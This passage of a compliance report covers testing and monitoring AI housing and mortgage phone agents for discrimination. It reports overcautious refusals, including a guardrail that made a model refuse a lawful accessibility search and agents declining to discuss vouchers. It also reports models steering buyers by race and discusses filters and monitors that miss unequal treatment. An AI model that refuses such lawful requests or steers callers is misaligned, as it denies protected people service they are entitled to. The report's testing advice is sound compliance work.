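A disparate-impact claim based only on the 500 pairs would be weak. Black callers got appointments at 93% of the white callers' rate, well above the 80% level below which employment regulators see a warning sign. The callers were also invented, so the results show how the agent treats people with equal finances, but a plaintiff would have to show how a particular policy affected the lender's actual leads.

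The borderline group's results would support a stronger case. Black callers in that group got appointments 65% of the time and white callers 76%, a ratio of 0.85. The lender would also have difficulty justifying the difference as a business necessity, since both callers in every pair met its 45% limit.

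## Correcting the agent, monitoring it and keeping records

A lender that finds a gap between Black and white callers has to fix the part of the system that caused it, whether that is the speech recognizer, the language model, its instructions or the lead score. Most of the remedies leave the model less to decide, and each has a drawback.

### The same search and the same facts

Samad and colleagues attribute steering to a model's "interpretive license", its freedom to decide what a buyer's request means. Telling the models to work out the buyer's priorities first did not stop the steering. With or without that instruction, more models usually steered when the prompt included a preference.

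A company can keep the agent from choosing which homes to mention. The agent asks for the price, number of bedrooms, commute and any access needs, and an ordinary search program finds the matching homes and sorts them by the caller's stated priorities. The agent then reads out the first five in that order. The program has to do the ranking as well as the search, because Jung and colleagues found steering even when models chose from a fixed list. Sorting this way would also have turned up many of the cheaper apartments that the models in Lo's audit missed. A mortgage agent can likewise read out every loan the loan engine returns.

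This makes the agent less flexible. If a buyer wants "somewhere with character," it will ask more questions before it answers. The model still turns the caller's words into search criteria, so the company should log those criteria. The company can then check every night, without knowing anyone's race, that callers with the same criteria got the same list while the listings were unchanged.

The agent should answer questions about schools, crime and who lives in an area with approved wording that the model cannot change. It might say, "I can't advise you on how safe an area is or who lives there. The police and the state education department publish figures, and I can search by price, size and distance to any address you give me." The agent should give this answer about every neighborhood, since pointing callers to crime figures only for Black neighborhoods may be steering. Some callers will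 find the answer unhelpful. The model also still has to recognize the question, so the company should test it with many phrasings.

### Reading figures back and offering a person

An agent should repeat income, debts, credit standing and down payment back to the person before it uses them, in words that make errors easy to notice. Rosa, whose income of $2,800 twice a month was recorded as $2,800 a month, might say yes to "twenty-eight hundred, correct?" because she did say those words. She would probably object to "So your total income is $2,800 a month, or $33,600 a year?"

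In the earlier illustration, 9.6% of one group's calls and 26.6% of the other's contained an error. If reading answers back to callers caught 80% of the errors, those shares would fall to 2.0% and 5.9%. The 80% is an assumption, and it could be lower for callers whose corrections the recognizer also mishears. Letting callers type figures on the keypad avoids that problem. Reading back might add 30 seconds to a call, and an agent that cannot spend that time on every call should at least do it before any refusal.

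The agent should transfer callers to a staff member if they ask for one, if it has asked them twice to repeat the same answer, if they need a language it does not speak well, or if they raise a disability request it cannot settle. If 5% of 100,000 callers a year are transferred and each takes ten minutes of staff time, the total is about 833 hours, less than half of one full-time job.

Callers transferred to a person can end up with worse service, as the fair housing groups alleged about Tenant Turner's slower path for voucher holders. A transferred caller should keep her place in the queue, and the agent should hold any viewing slot she wanted. The company should also compare how long transferred callers and other callers wait for an appointment.

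### What filters and instructions can do

An output filter checks the agent's reply before the caller hears it. Zillow built one for housing, and Zillow (2024) released it for others to use. Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *FairHome*, describe the roughly 75,000 examples they used to train it, each labeled as compliant or not with fair housing and lending law. They then compared it with a list of banned phrases and with general language models on 100 housing queries. Their published rates imply that 50 of the queries were violations, which gives these counts:

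| Filter | Violations caught, of 50 | Lawful queries wrongly flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned phrases | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 30 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B, with examples | 32 | 30 |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 39 | 4 |
| Zillow's classifier | 42 | 0 |

The classifier did best, but the test was small and used labels from the team that built it. Its true catch rate could be from about 71% to 92%, and its false alarm rate could be as high as 6%. The general models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do much better.

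Even a low rate of false alarms matters because most callers ask lawful questions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions lead to a violation, and the filter catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would stop 84 violations, miss 16 and block 198 lawful exchanges. Seven in ten of the blocked exchanges would have been lawful.

Overly broad filters would often block the people the law protects. Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) describes an instruction that told a model to refuse politely whenever a query mentioned a protected class. The model refused a lawful search for homes with accessible features. A banned-word list has the same weakness, since a ban on "Indian" would block searches for Indian Wells, California.

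An agent can easily make this mistake with vouchers. Under the FairHome guidelines, it is lawful to ask for homes that accept vouchers but a violation to say that a home does not accept them. An agent that refuses to discuss vouchers gives voucher holders less information than other renters get, much as the alleged refusals at Harbor's properties did.

Some of FairHome's labels could cause similar harm. One example is a reply, labeled a violation, that lists two addresses under the heading of rentals for a single mother. A filter that enforced this label would withhold the addresses from a woman who mentioned her child and give them to one who did not. The fair housing laws bind the company, not the caller, so the filter should check the agent's replies and leave callers free to describe themselves. Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* leaves developers to decide what happens after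 the classifier flags something. Usually the best choice is to replace the flagged reply with something useful, such as the approved voucher answer or the plain search results.

Recent research suggests that a company should count its AI agent's refusals by group. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that wrongful refusals on harmless tasks varied with the model and the persona in the prompt. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models refused harmful requests more often when the requests concerned historically marginalized groups. Neither study involved housing. A bias test that scores only the answers can miss such differences. In one set of tests in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a keyword rule flagged 67 replies as possible refusals. A hand check confirmed 63 of them, all from one model, Llama 3.1.

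Keyword rules are accurate enough for counting refusals. The rule that Haq and Saldías used raised no false alarms on 504 hand-checked replies and found 98.5% of the refusals. But they counted requests for clarification as refusals. A housing agent should often ask what a caller means by "safe", so a company should count those requests separately.

Developers of general safety filters also test whether the filters block harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) used harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A landlord could run a similar test by writing 200 lawful questions about vouchers, wheelchairs, children and places of worship, and counting how many its agent declines to answer.

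No filter of this kind can detect unequal treatment across calls. If an agent offers one caller six homes and another caller three, every sentence in both calls can be lawful on its own. The nightly comparison of search results and regular paired tests have to detect such differences.

### Monitoring live calls without knowing anyone's race

Paired tests use invented callers, so a company also needs to watch what happens to real callers. It can track requests to repeat an answer, abandoned calls, blocked replies and waiting times without any data on race. A lender usually has to estimate each lead's race to compare racial groups.

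The usual method of estimating a caller's race or ethnicity combines surname and address. For each group, an analyst multiplies the group's share of people with that surname by its share of the neighborhood's residents, divides by its share of the national population, and then scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose half of the people with a caller's surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups, while the national shares are 12%, 60% and 28%. Before scaling, the analyst would multiply the neighborhood's Black share by about 4.2, its white share by 0.75 and the share of other groups by about 0.18.

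| Where she lives | Black residents | White residents | Estimated chance that she is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white neighborhood | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Mostly Black neighborhood | 60% | 30% | 91% |

Both rows are for the same woman. If the lender assigns each lead to its most likely group, it counts her as white in the first neighborhood and Black in the second.

Such errors distort the measured gap. In the earlier lead-scoring example, loan officers quickly called 40% of white leads and 28% of Black leads. If 20% of the leads labeled Black were white, and 10% of those labeled white were Black, the measured rates would be 38.8% and 30.4%, a gap of 8.4 points instead of 12.

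That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets a call, which is often false. The method most easily identifies Black people who live in mostly Black neighborhoods. If the lead score penalizes those ZIP codes, the estimate will overstate the gap for Black leads overall. If the agent reacts to how people speak, wherever they live, the estimate will probably understate it. Surnames can also change with marriage, many leads give no address, and the method can't show whether someone has a disability or children. An estimated gap is therefore a reason to run a paired test but isn't a finding by itself.

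Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm in its 2026 rule that they may keep using such estimates to check their ECOA compliance. The bureau declined, saying that the answer would probably be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws. The rule therefore neither approves nor forbids the practice. Its ban on deliberate proxies concerns lending criteria, not monthly monitoring reports.

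Because the Bureau objects to balancing results between groups, a lender is safer legally if it uses the estimates to find faults, such as a speech recognizer that gets incomes wrong, and keeps them away from the agent, the lead score and the sales staff. It still has good reason to monitor, because disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws.

### When to stop a launch and when to test again

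A company should write its release rules before it sees any results, since a launch date makes almost any gap look tolerable. These rules use the 3-point margin and the interval from the equivalence test described earlier:

| Result of the test | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any discouraging remark, false claim that a home is taken, forbidden question or refusal to discuss a voucher | Stop, correct the agent and test again |
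| A statistically significant gap in the main outcome | Stop and find the cause |
| No significant gap, but the interval extends beyond 3 points | Run more pairs |
| No significant gap, and the interval lies within 3 points | Launch |

The first row allows no failures because a single sentence can break the law. One strange call in a thousand will sometimes delay a launch, but the company can usually prevent a repeat with a fixed answer.

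An agent that switches to a new language model should count as a new agent, even if its name, voice and instructions stay the same. The seven models that Samad and colleagues tested responded differently to identical prompts. Corrections may not carry over to the new model, since the kind of fairness instruction that helped GPT-4 Turbo did not consistently help smaller models. An update may also make the agent fairer, but the company will not know until it tests the agent.

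The company should also retest after any change to the speech recognizer, the instructions, the search program, the lead score or the filter, after adding a city or language, and after a credible complaint. The size of the test can depend on the change. The 155 pairs that could detect a 10-point gap in the earlier example are a reasonable check after a small edit to the instructions, but a new model or recognizer needs the full test. The company should repeat the small test every few months, because a vendor may change something without announcing it.

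After a new version passes its tests, it can take a random 5% of calls for a week while the old one handles the rest. Because the split is random, a rise in abandoned calls or transfers under the new version suggests that the update caused it. The company should keep the old version ready to take over.

### The self-test privilege

Testing creates evidence that an opponent might use, so in 1996 Congress created a self-test privilege under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. It protects the results of certain voluntary tests by lenders. The CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* and a parallel HUD rule (1997) give the details. Where the privilege applies, government agencies and people suing under these laws cannot use the results to prove a violation. They can obtain them only to set a penalty or remedy after a court finds a violation or the lender admits one.

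HUD's self-testing privilege covers only lending, so a landlord that tests an AI leasing agent can't use it. The landlord would have to rely on attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which is a reason to have a lawyer direct the test.

A lender's test must be voluntary, and its specific purpose must be to check compliance with the law. It must also produce facts that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. Paired tests fit this definition well, and the CFPB's commentary names them as an example. A review of last month's transcripts fits badly because it analyzes records the lender already has. A lender could argue that a call that never became an application is not a credit record, but it should assume that regulators and plaintiffs can get access to its live monitoring.

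HUD deliberately limited the privilege. In a 1994 survey, about 78% of large banks and similar institutions already compared loan files or used statistical models, so they needed no further incentive, and a wider privilege would have hidden evidence. Some commenters objected that paired tests were expensive, used small samples and were impractical in rural areas, where testers would stand out. Those objections are much weaker for an AI phone agent, which can take hundreds of test calls in a few days and has no way to recognize testers as outsiders.

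The privilege covers the test's results, data and analysis, but not the fact that the lender ran a test or the test's method, scope and dates. If a test also measures customer satisfaction, only the part designed to check compliance qualifies, so the fair lending test should be a separate project with its own written purpose.

**The duty to correct.** If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It must treat the testers as if they were real applicants, so it cannot dismiss a 6-point gap because the callers were fictitious. It must identify the likely cause, assess how far the problem extends, and act to remedy both the cause and its effects. If someone challenges the privilege before this work is finished, the lender needs at least a plan and a way to show progress.

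A company that tests its agent with invented callers owes those testers nothing, and the test does not oblige it to search old loan files for victims. The company would still be sensible to call back the real borderline leads the agent turned away. The CFPB's commentary says that inviting someone to reapply does not by itself disclose the test results.

A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, or if it uses them in its defense. So a lender that argues it could not have known about a discouraging remark, because careful testing never revealed one, would have to produce the tests. The privilege also does not apply to a suit brought only under a state's fair lending law, though the lender can ask the court to limit who sees the results.

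Until July 2026, Regulation B listed "a prospective applicant who alleges a violation" of the discouragement ban among the people who could not obtain a lender's self-test results. The CFPB deleted that phrase and left only "applicant". State attorneys general warned that lenders would test less if prospective applicants could use the results against them. An industry group expected costly disputes over whether lenders had to hand over the results.

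The CFPB calls the deletion a technical correction. It reasons that only an "aggrieved applicant" can sue under ECOA, so a prospective applicant who can sue must also be an "applicant" under the privilege, and one who cannot sue has no case in which to demand the results. This reasoning is sound, but it does not rule out a court citing the deletion to read "applicant" broadly when deciding who may sue and narrowly when applying the privilege. The Bureau's written explanation would be strong evidence against that reading. A cautious lender can also have its lawyers direct the test, since the privilege leaves other legal protections in place.

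### Records and vendor contracts

Regulation B requires a lender to keep all written or recorded information about a self-test for 25 months after the test ends, and longer if it knows of an investigation or lawsuit. A lender that cannot produce these records when someone challenges the self-test privilege can lose it. Lenders must generally keep applications for at least 25 months too. Since applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, a lender that deletes everything after 25 months could face a claim in 2031 over a 2026 call and have no record of what its agent said.

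Keeping transcripts, lead scores and routing decisions for five years is safer. Each call's record should also identify the versions of the model, the instructions and the speech recognizer, and include the search results, the figures read back and any reply the filter blocked. Recordings are more sensitive and more expensive to keep, but Rosa's transcript contained the same mistake as her record, so the lender should keep the audio at least for calls that ended in a refusal or a low score.

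Much of this information sits on a vendor's computers, so the contract should settle access to it before the first call:

- **Transcripts and logs.** The company can export every transcript, recording and score, including after the contract ends, and the vendor keeps them for the agreed period.
- **Change notices.** The vendor gives notice, for example 30 days, before it changes the model, recognizer, filter or scoring rules, and it can freeze or restore a version.
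- **Testing rights.** The company and its auditors may place calls under invented names, in bulk and without warning, on the live system as well as a copy.
- **Corrections.** The vendor passes on complaints promptly and fixes faults by a deadline, and the company can switch the agent off in the meantime.
- **Confidentiality.** The vendor may not disclose test results.

The confidentiality clause protects the privilege, because a lender can also lose it if someone else with lawful access to the results discloses them. If the vendor advertised that its agent had shown no racial gap in a lender's test, the lender might have to hand over the rest of the results.
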